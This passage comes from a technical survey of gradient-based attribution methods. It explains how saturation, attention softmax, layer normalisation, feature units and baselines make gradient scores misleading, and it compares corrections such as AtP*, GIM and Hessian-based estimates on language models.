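The same paper has a clearer example from an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and controls its memory with sigmoid and tanh units. After the words "the shareholders claimed more", the network gave "than" a probability of 0.53. Softmax is close to its steepest at that probability, so it did little to shrink the scores.

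| | the | shareholders | claimed | more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 |
| IG | −0.1814 | −0.1363 | 0.1890 | 0.6609 |

The word that best predicts "than" is "more". IG ranks it first, but the gradient ranks it third by size, with a negative sign. In a second example, the network predicted a repeated token, "ual", with a probability of 0.006. The gradient scores ran from about 1e-6 to 7e-5, and the low probability partly explains why they are so small. The gradient ranked "after" above the earlier "ual", which IG ranked first by a wide margin. These are two selected sentences, but the curves for twenty passages of test data also suggest saturation, since the predicted probability levelled off in 19 of them as the word vectors approached their full length.

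The flat region varied in size between networks. In a third model, which predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, the output was flat only for α between 0.9 and 1.

Accurate networks can be saturated even though saturation is known to hinder training. Sundararajan and his co-authors suggest that the gradient for an important feature vanishes only after the network has learned to use it, when the input is far from the decision boundary. They don't test this hypothesis.

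### Saturation set by hand

In a trained network, nobody knows for certain which features should rank first. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) avoids this problem by using an LSTM with hand-chosen weights, so the correct features and the degree of saturation are both known.

One of these networks reads a string of a's, b's, c's and d's and decides whether it contains any of four ordered pairs, such as an a with a b somewhere after it. In the string "accb", the a and the b are both necessary and the two c's are irrelevant. The network's counters increase in steps of tanh(u), and raising u pushes the tanh further into its flat region. Hao varied u from 0.6 to 64 without changing the classifications.

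As u increased, the scores for a fell and those for b rose under the plain gradient, gradient × input and IG, although both letters were equally necessary. This shift began before the scores disappeared. At u = 8, the gradient × input heatmap showed zero for every letter. Those zeros may have been very small numbers, because the slope of tanh at 8 is about 4.5e-7 and Hao's main set of heatmaps displays anything within 1e-5 of zero as 0.

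IG still gave nonzero scores at u = 64, but its heatmaps for u = 8, 16 and 64 looked different from one another, although the counter steps in the three networks differed by less than 0.001. On another network, which predicts the next closing bracket in a string and feeds very large numbers into a tanh, all the gradient methods, including IG, returned only zeros. If the output for a string differs from the output at the baseline, completeness means that the exact IG can't be zero for every symbol. IG probably returned zeros because the output changes within a very short stretch of the path, which a sum over a limited number of points misses.

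Saturation also affected layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which doesn't use gradients directly. LRP starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, in proportion to their contributions. Hao applied it to an LSTM that checks whether a string has more a's than b's by counting up and down. When the letters so far are evenly balanced, the counter returns to zero. A unit at zero contributes nothing, so LRP gives all the preceding letters a score of zero. How close the counter comes to zero depends on the LSTM's gates, the sigmoids that control its memory. Hao varied the input m to these gates and tested each version on 1,000 random strings.

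| Gate input m | Average counter value at balance | Accuracy | Strings with blank LRP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −8.7e-3 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | −1.3e-3 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 8 | −1.8e-4 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 12 | −3.3e-6 | 100% | 99.8% |

The networks with m = 6 and m = 12 make almost the same predictions, but LRP assigns no relevance to the balanced opening letters in 6.5 per cent of strings for one network and in nearly all strings for the other.

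Hao also compared two networks that solve the letter-pair task perfectly, one using counters and the other simulating a finite-state machine. The test repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter until no pair remained, so a good ranking should need few deletions. The best possible result was to delete 43 per cent of the string. With gradient × input, the test deleted an average of 66 per cent for the counter network and 96 per cent for the finite-state network. The second result was the same as with random deletion, because gradient × input gave a nonzero score only to the last letter.

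Hand-built networks show what can go wrong, but their weights are more extreme than training would normally produce. LSTMs and the 2014 Inception design are old architectures, and neither study measured how often saturation distorts rankings in current models.

### Whether a zero gradient is an error

In the sigmoid example, raising a from 2 to 2.01 changes the output by about 2e-10, as the gradient predicts. The gradient correctly ranks b first for someone choosing which feature to adjust slightly. This ranking is wrong only if the user takes it to show what the prediction depends on.

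Gradient × input is harder to defend because it estimates the effect of setting a to zero as 4e-8, when the actual effect is 0.5.

Sarpong and Commey discuss a formal requirement called sensitivity: if an input differs from its baseline in exactly one feature, and the two outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this wherever the function is flat at the input. But sensitivity is defined by comparison with a baseline, which the plain gradient doesn't use. A correctly calculated gradient can therefore violate sensitivity, and the violation shows only that the gradient can't replace a comparison with a baseline.

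With redundant features, even the effect of removing one depends on which others are removed with it. In the ReLU example, removing *a* alone doesn't change the output as long as *b* is present, so zero is the right score for that removal. But removing both drops the output from 1 to 0, so zero is wrong as a measure of *a*'s share in the output.

How much saturation matters in a real network also depends on the test. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) proposed conductance, a version of IG for hidden units, in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, partly to deal with saturation. They switched off filters (groups of units that detect one pattern across an image) in Inception one at a time for 100 images and recorded the fall in the top class's logit. These effects correlated at 0.92 with gradient × activation, the counterpart of gradient × input for hidden units, and at 0.79 with conductance. They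 point out that switching off one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient, which favours the gradient method. The test also covered only about ten top-ranked filters per image, so it would largely have missed important filters that saturation had pushed down the list.

Small classifiers trained on the filters that conductance ranked highest were more accurate than those trained on the filters that gradient × activation ranked highest. With five filters, average accuracy over four sets of image labels was 69 per cent for conductance and 57 per cent for gradient × activation. With twenty filters, the gap narrowed to about 3 percentage points.

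## Attention, layer normalisation and internal components

A gradient can also be tiny when no activation function is flat, because changing one number inside the network can cause opposing changes in others. In transformers, attention divides a fixed total weight among the tokens of a text, so raising one token's share lowers the rest. Layer normalisation fixes the size of a vector, so enlarging one part of it shrinks the others. Either operation can give an important feature or component a score near zero while a minor one keeps a normal score.

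### Patching and its gradient estimate

The components of a transformer read from and add to the residual stream, a running sum that holds one vector per token. The main components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, small networks that process each token separately. Researchers often score these components instead of the input tokens.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation h on one prompt with its activation h + δ on a second prompt, which might differ in a single name. The effect on the output f is

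effect = f(h + δ) − f(h)

Each component needs a separate run of the network. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the language model Chinchilla 70B, where a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one gradient, taken at h:

estimate = Σᵢ δᵢ × ∂f/∂hᵢ

This is the counterpart of gradient × input, with the second prompt instead of zero as the baseline. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every component.

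The estimate is a sum over the entries of h, so a near-zero score can come from large parts that cancel. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of patching an activation's orthogonal parts add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole activation. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole when the other parts move the output in the opposite direction. If one part scores 1 and the other −0.99999, the whole scores 1e-5, and a user who discards the activation as negligible discards both parts.

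### How attention scores lose their gradient

For each token, an attention head takes the dot product of a query vector q with the key vector kⱼ of every token j it can attend to. This gives an attention score aⱼ = q · kⱼ, which most models also divide by a constant. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights sⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1. The head's output o is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, Σⱼ sⱼvⱼ.

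Let gₖ = ∂f/∂sₖ be the slope of the network's output with respect to weight k. It is large if copying more of token k's value vector would raise f. Raising the score aⱼ raises token j's weight and lowers all the others:

∂sⱼ/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)

∂sₖ/∂aⱼ = −sⱼsₖ for k ≠ j

The chain rule combines these into

∂f/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)gⱼ − Σ_{k≠j} sⱼsₖgₖ

Since 1 − sⱼ is the sum of the other weights, this simplifies to the formula that Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*:

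∂f/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σ_{k≠j} sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Extreme attention weights make the gradient through the softmax small. If one token has a weight of 0.99999, the others share 0.00001, so the product sⱼsₖ for any two different tokens is at most about 1e-5. This saturation doesn't affect the whole head. The gradient with respect to a value vector vⱼ is sⱼ × ∂f/∂o, which is largest when sⱼ is close to 1. The value vector of the heavily weighted token can therefore have a normal gradient while the query and keys that determine the weights have tiny ones. Ranking all these vectors by gradient places the queries and keys too low.

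The gradient also vanishes when the tokens that receive most of the weight contribute equally, even if no weight is close to 1. In an example from Edin and colleagues, the weights are [0.5, 0.5, 0] and the values [1, 1, 0]. Taking the head's output as f, so that the slopes gₖ equal the values, the gradient for the first score is

0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0

The gradients for the other two scores are also 0. Masking the first token moves its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Only masking both tokens lowers the output to 0.

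A real softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0. Scores of 0, 0 and −10 produce nearly the same weights:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.49999 | 0.49999 | 0.00002 |
| Value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient for the attention score | 1.1e-5 | 1.1e-5 | −2.3e-5 |
| Change in output if the token is masked | −2.3e-5 | −2.3e-5 | 2.3e-5 |

Token 3 has the largest gradient in absolute value, although the head gives it very little weight and the other two tokens together account for the entire output. The three gradients add up to zero for any set of weights, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged.

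Edin and colleagues call this effect attention self-repair. They prove that if g is the same for all tokens with weights above some threshold ε, the gradient for each of their scores is at most ε × sⱼ × Σₖ|gⱼ − gₖ|, where k runs over the tokens below the threshold. To measure how often this happens, they examined the 1 per cent of attention weights that mattered most to the output and counted a case of self-repair wherever at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal slopes. Every input had such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, masking the two highest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of masking each alone. The thresholds were chosen for convenience, so the counts show that self-repair is common but don't measure how much it distorts a typical ranking.

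### Recomputing the softmax

AtP*, a method from Kramár and colleagues, corrects the error from saturated attention. When only one key changes, the softmax behaves like a sigmoid of that key's score. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, whose scores differ by 10, so the first has a weight of 0.99995. If replacing the first token's key with the one from the second prompt lowers its score by 12, its weight falls by 0.88. The slope of the sigmoid at the starting point predicts a fall of 0.0005, which is about 1,600 times too small.

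AtP* computes the new attention weights s′ exactly and uses the gradient only from there on:

corrected estimate = Σₖ (s′ₖ − sₖ) × gₖ

Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward runs. The correction doesn't remove self-repair. If masking token 1 changes the weights from [0.5, 0.5, 0] to [0, 1, 0], the corrected estimate is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. This is correct for a method that estimates the effect of patching one component, because the actual effect of masking only token 1 is also 0.

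Kramár and colleagues also found components whose estimates were too small because two effects nearly cancelled. A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11 per cent, the indirect estimate is −0.999 and the total is 0.001, a hundred times too small. GradDrop, the other half of AtP*, sets the gradient through one layer at a time to zero and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This prevents most cancellations but needs one backward pass per layer.

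Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on the Pythia family of language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country, plain attribution patching ranked many queries and keys far too low. Replacing many of these changed an attention weight substantially, as saturation would predict, and the softmax correction accounted for most of the improvement. GradDrop raised the scores of a few badly underestimated neurons. For the three most significant, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two ratios are consistent with cancellation between direct and indirect effects, but the third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation can't explain its low score. GradDrop also helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the prompt.

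Their main comparison counted the forward runs each method needed to find the components with the largest effects and confirm them by activation patching. Attribution patching already needed fewer than the other methods they tried, and AtP* generally needed fewer still. So plain attribution patching usually ranks important components near the top, and its serious errors are the minority it misses.

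### Flattening the softmax

Edin and colleagues try to estimate a different quantity, the effect of changing several interacting attention scores at once. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes only the backward pass. One change, the temperature-adjusted softmax gradient, divides the attention scores by 2 and recomputes the weights used in the gradient formula. This makes the weights more equal, so tokens with different values count for more and the differences gⱼ − gₖ no longer all vanish.

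With the scores 0, 0 and −10, the gradients grow roughly a hundredfold, to about 1e-3. Token 3 still ranks first, because the three gradients still add up to zero and the first two remain equal. In this example, the adjustment therefore helps only when comparing the head's queries and keys with other parts of the network. Edin and colleagues arrived at the adjustment by experiment rather than derivation, and very high temperatures made the results worse.

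GIM also halves the gradient at three kinds of multiplication: query by key, attention weight by value, and the product inside gated MLPs. This is meant to correct the double counting that occurs when gradient × input is applied to x₁x₂. For example, if X = 3, the query is 4X and the key is 5X, the score is 12 × 15 = 180, but X times the gradient is 360. A path through several such multiplications is halved at each one, so the correction doesn't scale all attributions equally. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too coarse when a component affects the query much more than the key.

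GIM was evaluated on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well a method finds circuits. The method ranks the connections between components. The benchmark then keeps only the highest-ranked connections, replaces the rest with activations from another prompt, and measures how much of the original logit difference remains. Its CPR measure averages this fraction over circuits of different sizes. CPR can exceed 1 because leaving out components that work against the right answer can raise the logit difference above that of the full network. Its CMD measure is the average distance from the full network's result, so lower is better.

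| Method | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching with path averaging | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM has a large advantage only on CPR, which ranks connections by signed score. CMD ranks them by absolute size, and there even plain attribution patching is nearly as good. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones, and they regard CMD as flawed because it penalises methods for finding harmful components. But sorting attributions by absolute size is closer to what CMD does, so GIM's lead on CPR may not carry over.

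GIM can also score input tokens. Edin and colleagues tested this by measuring comprehensiveness, the average fall in the output as they removed tokens from the top of the ranking downwards. GIM beat gradient × input and IG in nearly all of their comparisons across seven language models and six datasets. For Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, comprehensiveness was 0.09 for gradient × input and 0.59 for GIM. GIM scored 0.53 without the temperature adjustment, 0.37 without its change to layer normalisation and 0.09 without the halving. The temperature adjustment, which corrects for self-repair, therefore contributed the least in this case, and adding it alone to the plain gradient gave inconsistent results across models.

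### Why layer normalisation makes scores cancel

Layer normalisation takes the vector x of one token, subtracts the mean μ of its entries and divides by their standard deviation σ:

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + c)

The small constant c prevents division by zero. The layer then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias, but neither step affects the argument below.

If c is negligible, multiplying x by any positive number t leaves x̂ unchanged, because the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor. Suppose the rest of the network uses x only through x̂. Then f(tx) = f(x) for every t, so the derivative of f(tx) with respect to t is zero. At t = 1, the chain rule gives

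Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0

The left-hand side is gradient × input summed over the vector. Individual entries can have large scores, but the positive and negative ones cancel exactly. With the constant included, a small residue remains:

Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ = c/(σ² + c) × Σᵢ x̂ᵢ × ∂f/∂x̂ᵢ

If c is 1e-5 and the variance σ² is 1, the sum is about 1e-5 times the corresponding sum for the normalised vector.

BERT, a language model from 2018, meets the condition at its input. For each token, it adds a word embedding, a position embedding and a segment embedding (vectors for the word, its place in the text and the passage it belongs to), and normalises the sum before any other layer uses it. Users who want one score per token often compute gradient × input for this sum and add up the several hundred entries of the product. In exact arithmetic, every token's total is zero apart from the residue. BERT usually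 has c = 1e-12, so even at a variance of 0.001 the factor c/(σ² + c) is about 1e-9. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are probably larger. The totals therefore can't show which tokens matter, and dividing them by the largest one only enlarges the residue.

Taking the length of each token's score vector, summing absolute values, or computing the scores just after the normalisation avoids the cancellation. Scoring only the word embedding also generally gives a nonzero total, but the totals for all three embeddings must still add up to zero. The word's score therefore equals the combined score of its position and segment embeddings with the sign reversed, which a user is unlikely to expect a word score to measure.

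The result fails wherever part of the vector bypasses the normalisation. In GPT-2 and most later language models, each layer normalises a copy of the residual stream, processes the copy and adds the output to the original vector. Doubling the original vector doubles the part that bypasses the layer but not the layer's contribution, so the output changes and the scores needn't add up to zero. At the end of the network, however, the final vector, which is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the components, reaches the logits only through one last normalisation. If a user scores each of these parts by its direct effect on a logit with gradient × activation, the scores therefore add up to zero.

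### Freezing the normalisation factor

The same cancellation affects single components. Edin and colleagues describe a zero-sum dynamic: when one component's output grows, layer normalisation scales down all the others, and when that output is removed, it scales them up. Rushing and Nanda had described this as a form of self-repair in 2024. GIM avoids this effect by treating the normalisation factor as a constant during the backward pass.

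The effect appears in a simplified normalisation that divides two numbers by the length of the vector they form. Its first output is f = x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²). At the point (3, 4), the length is 5 and f is 0.6.

| | x₁ = 3 | x₂ = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Gradient × input, length frozen at 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fall in output when the feature is set to 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | – |

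Freezing the length restores the full score of x₁ and makes the scores add up to the output. But it gives x₂ a score of 0, although removing x₂ would raise the output from 0.6 to 1. Frozen scores measure what each part adds to the output at the current length and leave out its effect on that length.

According to Edin and colleagues, *XAI for Transformers* (Ali et al., 2022) treats the attention weights as constants too. This also prevents attention self-repair from shrinking the scores, but discards everything the queries and keys contribute.

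Freezing the normalisation doesn't help every model. On the Wikipedia questions, leaving this step out of GIM lowered comprehensiveness from 0.69 to 0.36 for Llama-3.2 1B. But for Qwen-2.5 3B, comprehensiveness was as high or higher without it on all six datasets.

### Measuring the error with second derivatives

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, approach the problem without singling out any one operation. They split the effect of a patch into three terms:

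f(h + δ) − f(h) = δ · ∇f + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is attribution patching's estimate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the activation, so the second term measures how much the slope changes in the direction of the patch. These derivatives depend on the whole network after the patched component, including attention and normalisation layers. Software can compute δᵀHδ with one additional backward pass, without building the matrix.

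Adding the second term to the estimate gives a corrected estimate. Zhang and Wang also use it to define a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|)

When R is far below 1, curvature barely alters the estimate. When R is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. Multiplying f by 1e-5 scales the numerator and denominator of R equally, so R doesn't depend on the size of the attributions, and a score of 1e-9 can be more reliable than a score of 0.5. On attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, R had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the actual relative error, so it is informative but far from exact.

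A high R doesn't mean the correction will work. For the saturated function sigmoid(10a) + 0.01b, replacing a = 2 with 0 has an estimated effect of −4e-8, and the second-order term is −4e-7. R is 10, which is a clear warning. But the corrected estimate is still only −4.5e-7, while the actual effect is −0.5, because almost all the change happens far from the starting point. Zhang and Wang handle large patches by dividing them into several steps and correcting each one.

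They tested both versions on fourteen combinations of model and task, with models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The results below include two tasks: choosing the right name in sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk, and recalling a fact.

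| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 54.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | 89.5% |

The correction works well for names in most models and hardly at all for facts. On Pythia-410M, a single correction doubled the error because the patches were too large for it. Zhang and Wang also report that correction reduced the error of the top five attention heads by 72 to 90 per cent, but these figures match the median errors over all heads in their appendix. For the top five, a single correction reached a 72 per cent reduction on only one of the fourteen combinations.

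The correction changes the estimates more than their order. Attribution patching's ranking of the heads in GPT-2 on the names task had a Kendall correlation of 0.568 with the true ranking, and the corrected ranking had 0.567. The Kendall correlation is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Individual heads can still change rank substantially. Head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated tokens, has the seventh-largest effect of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174, compared with a true value of 0.765, and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised its estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th.

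### Whether local fixes miss the main error

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network's response after the patched component, and that AtP* and GIM miss this error because they correct only local curvature. Their evidence comes from neurons, for which they compared the curvature of the whole network with respect to a neuron's input u with φ″(u), the curvature of its activation function alone. The whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Using φ″(u) to correct the estimates produced errors above 750 per cent.

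This comparison, as the paper describes it, leaves out the slope of f with respect to the neuron's output. By the chain rule, the activation function contributes φ″(u) multiplied by that slope. The slope varies between neurons and can have either sign, so φ″(u) alone would be a poor predictor even if all the curvature were local.

Other results in the same paper suggest that local curvature matters a lot for neurons. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2 per cent for patches to a neuron's input but only 4.3 per cent for patches to its output. Both kinds of patch pass through the same later layers, so most of the error for inputs probably comes from the neuron's own activation function. Kramár and colleagues chose to patch neuron outputs because the network responds to them more linearly. Zhang and Wang's claim is more plausible for attention heads, because they patched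 each head's output, so any curvature must come from later layers.

They also compared the methods directly on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M:

| Method | Error for attention heads | Error for neuron inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4.4% | 35.2% |
| AtP* | 2.9% | 33.8% |
| GIM | 2.6% | 31.4% |
| Hessian correction | 1.0% | 11.7% |

AtP* and GIM removed more than a third of the error for heads with about a third of the Hessian correction's compute, but they removed little of the error for neurons. The AtP* result is weak evidence about the original method, because Zhang and Wang reimplemented it from the paper. They describe GradDrop as suppressing components whose activation region changes, whereas the original version by Kramár and colleagues sets the gradient to zero one layer at a time. The test also patched head outputs, but the softmax correction in AtP* is for patches to queries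 and keys.

GIM improved results for the typical head here, but on the five largest effects it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. GIM isn't designed to predict the effect of patching one component, though, and the methods rank differently on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which removes many components together. The CPR scores below come from two papers, but their results for plain attribution patching agree closely on these five tests.

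| Model and task | Attribution patching | Hessian correction, five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 1.19 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.27 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.28 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.97 | 2.52 |

GIM scored higher on both Qwen tests than activation patching of single connections, which scored 1.21 and 0.85. So a perfect estimate of each separate effect is not the best guide to which components to keep together. Zhang and Wang's correction also treats components one at a time. It omits the mixed second derivatives that the interaction between two components depends on, and calculating them for every pair would take too much computation.

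Edin and colleagues write that the choice between separate and joint effects depends on the causal question, as it does for redundant input features. For joint effects, GIM assumes that all interacting attention scores change together. They call this assumption naive, because it is hard to know which scores in later layers a change in an early layer will affect.

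## Input units, feature scaling and the number of inputs

Input units and the number of inputs can also make gradients tiny, even in a network with no saturated units. The gradient for an income in dollars is a thousandth of the gradient for the same income in thousands of dollars. In a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, each value contributes only a tiny share of the output. Changing units can change the ranking of features. Adding more pixels usually preserves the pixels' ranking, but it can distort comparisons between pixels and other kinds of input.

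### Changing the unit of a feature

Suppose one network takes a weight x in kilograms, and a second makes the same predictions from the weight in grams, x̃ = 1000x. The second network computes f̃(x̃) = f(x̃/1000), so by the chain rule

∂f̃/∂x̃ = (1/1000) × ∂f/∂x

Converting a feature from kilograms to grams makes its slope a thousand times smaller, because a gram is a thousandth of a kilogram. The other features' slopes stay the same, so the conversion can move that feature from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

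Take a model that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan:

log-odds = 0.00002 × income in dollars + 0.05 × age in years

Among the applicants, income has a standard deviation of $30,000 and age one of 15 years.

| Units | Gradient for income | Gradient for age | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars, years | 0.00002 | 0.05 | age, income |
| Thousands of dollars, years | 0.02 | 0.05 | age, income |
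| Tens of thousands of dollars, years | 0.2 | 0.05 | income, age |
| Standard deviations of each | 0.6 | 0.75 | age, income |

With income in dollars, the gradients differ by a factor of 2,500, and a user might discard income because its score is only 2e-5. The last row contains the standardised gradients:

standardised gradientᵢ = σᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

where σᵢ is the feature's standard deviation. For income this is 30,000 × 0.00002 = 0.6, and for age it is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75. A typical difference in income therefore changes the prediction almost as much as a typical difference in age. Recording income in cents would multiply its standard deviation by 100 and divide its gradient by 100, leaving 0.6.

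Many programs convert the data to z-scores before training, by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation σᵢ. The gradient with respect to a z-score is already a standardised gradient, so multiplying it by σᵢ again would be a mistake. If the conversion is part of the function that the software differentiates, the gradient is with respect to the feature in its original units. The user needs to know whether the software takes the gradient with respect to the z-scores or the original features.

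A standardised gradient reflects a typical difference between applicants, not one applicant's own values. For a 40-year-old who earns $60,000, gradient × input gives 1.2 for income and 2.0 for age. For a 40-year-old who earns $150,000, it gives 3.0 for income and 2.0 for age, so income ranks first. The standardised gradients are 0.6 for income and 0.75 for age for both applicants, so age ranks first for both.

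### Pixels

Images seldom have this problem, because all their pixels share a scale. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many networks take values from 0 to 1. Dividing the pixels by 255 multiplies every gradient by 255, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same. For example, a gradient of 1e-5 per brightness level becomes 0.00255 per full range.

Many image pipelines then convert each colour channel to z-scores, which multiplies the gradients by that channel's standard deviation. For the small CIFAR photographs, *Attribution Mask* (Lee and Chang, 2021) used standard deviations of 0.267 for red, 0.256 for green and 0.276 for blue. These factors differ by at most 8 per cent, so the conversion can only swap the order of gradients that were nearly tied and come from different channels.

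### Changing the zero point

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the size of a degree and moves the zero. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.1 per degree Celsius and the temperature is 20 °C. The last column below uses a baseline of 10 °C, which is 50 °F or 283.15 kelvin.

| Scale | Gradient | Gradient × input | IG from 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Kelvin | 0.1 | 29.3 | 1.0 |
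| Fahrenheit | 0.056 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

A degree is the same size in kelvin and Celsius, so the gradient is the same on both scales. At 20 °C, however, gradient × input is nearly fifteen times larger in kelvin, because the temperature is measured from absolute zero instead of the freezing point of water. A pure change of unit, such as recording the investment in cents, changes the gradient but not gradient × input.

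The general case is x̃ = cx + d, with the model adjusted so that its predictions stay the same. The gradient becomes (1/c) × ∂f/∂x. Gradient × input becomes

(cx + d) × (1/c) × ∂f/∂x = (x + d/c) × ∂f/∂x

so c cancels from the original product, but the shift adds d/c times the gradient. In IG, the distance from the baseline becomes (cx + d) − (cx′ + d) = c(x − x′). The shift drops out, and c cancels against the 1/c in the average gradient. This works only if the user converts the baseline x′ by the same formula as the input. A baseline left at 0 stands for a different temperature on each scale.

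This property of IG is called affine scale invariance. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, write it as

A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F∘T⁻¹)

where A is the attribution method, T converts the units, and F∘T⁻¹ is the model that first converts them back. They point out that the original IG paper has T in place of T⁻¹. That version would convert the units a second time, so that an income of $60,000, already converted to 6,000,000 cents, would enter the model as 600,000,000. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves the property, by the same cancellation as above, for a family of path methods that includes the cost-sharing method on which IG is based.

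### Shifted digits and a hidden cat

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* shows what a moved zero does to image attributions. Its first network has three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, with pixels from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second network takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black is −1 and white is 0. Instead of retraining, the researchers changed the biases of the first layer to cancel the shift:

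b₂ = b₁ − w·m

Here w is a unit's weights and m is the shift, in this case −1 for every pixel. Both networks make the same predictions, with 98.3 per cent accuracy, and have the same gradients.

The gradient maps were identical, but the maps for gradient × input and for IG with a zero baseline changed. MNIST digits are white strokes on black. In the second encoding a white pixel has the value 0, so gradient × input gives the brightest parts of the digit a score of zero, and the black background can receive large scores. Both results are correctly calculated, but scores in the first encoding estimate the effect of turning a pixel black, while scores in the second estimate the effect of turning it white.

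The shift did not change the IG maps when the baseline was a black image, which the paper defines as an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. That value moves from 0 to −1 along with the images. The researchers then added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again adjusted the biases to cancel it. The predictions stayed the same, but the checkerboard appeared in the IG maps with either baseline. In the last test, they calculated the shift that would make gradient × input reproduce a drawing of a cat for one digit, and limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit remained visible. A cat appeared in the maps for gradient × input and for IG with both baselines, although it had no influence on the prediction.

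The checkerboard result is compatible with affine scale invariance, because the experiment used a uniform image instead of the black image's shifted counterpart, which is a black image plus the checkerboard. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, repeated the uniform shift, moved the zero baseline by the same amount and recovered the original attributions. Tan also reports that moving the baseline failed to restore them after a cross-shaped shift. With exact IG, this failure can't happen if the biases cancel the shift completely. Perhaps the biases didn't, since a convolutional layer has only one bias per filter and can't cancel a shift that varies from pixel to pixel.

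A user is more likely to run into this problem by accident. After Lee and Chang's conversion to z-scores, a black CIFAR pixel has the values −1.90, −1.90 and −1.60, and a pixel of zeros is the dataset's average colour. Passing an array of zeros as the "black" baseline therefore compares the photograph with a nearly grey image. Preprocessing the black image in the same way as the photograph avoids this error.

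### House prices with and without normalisation

In *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024) demonstrated affine scale invariance on real estate data from New Taipei City. Their model predicts a house's value from six features by Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth curve through the data and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. They calculated IG for one house, with the average house as the baseline, once with normalised inputs and once without. The attributions were identical, even though the input values were very different. The house's above-average distance from a subway station lowered its predicted value.

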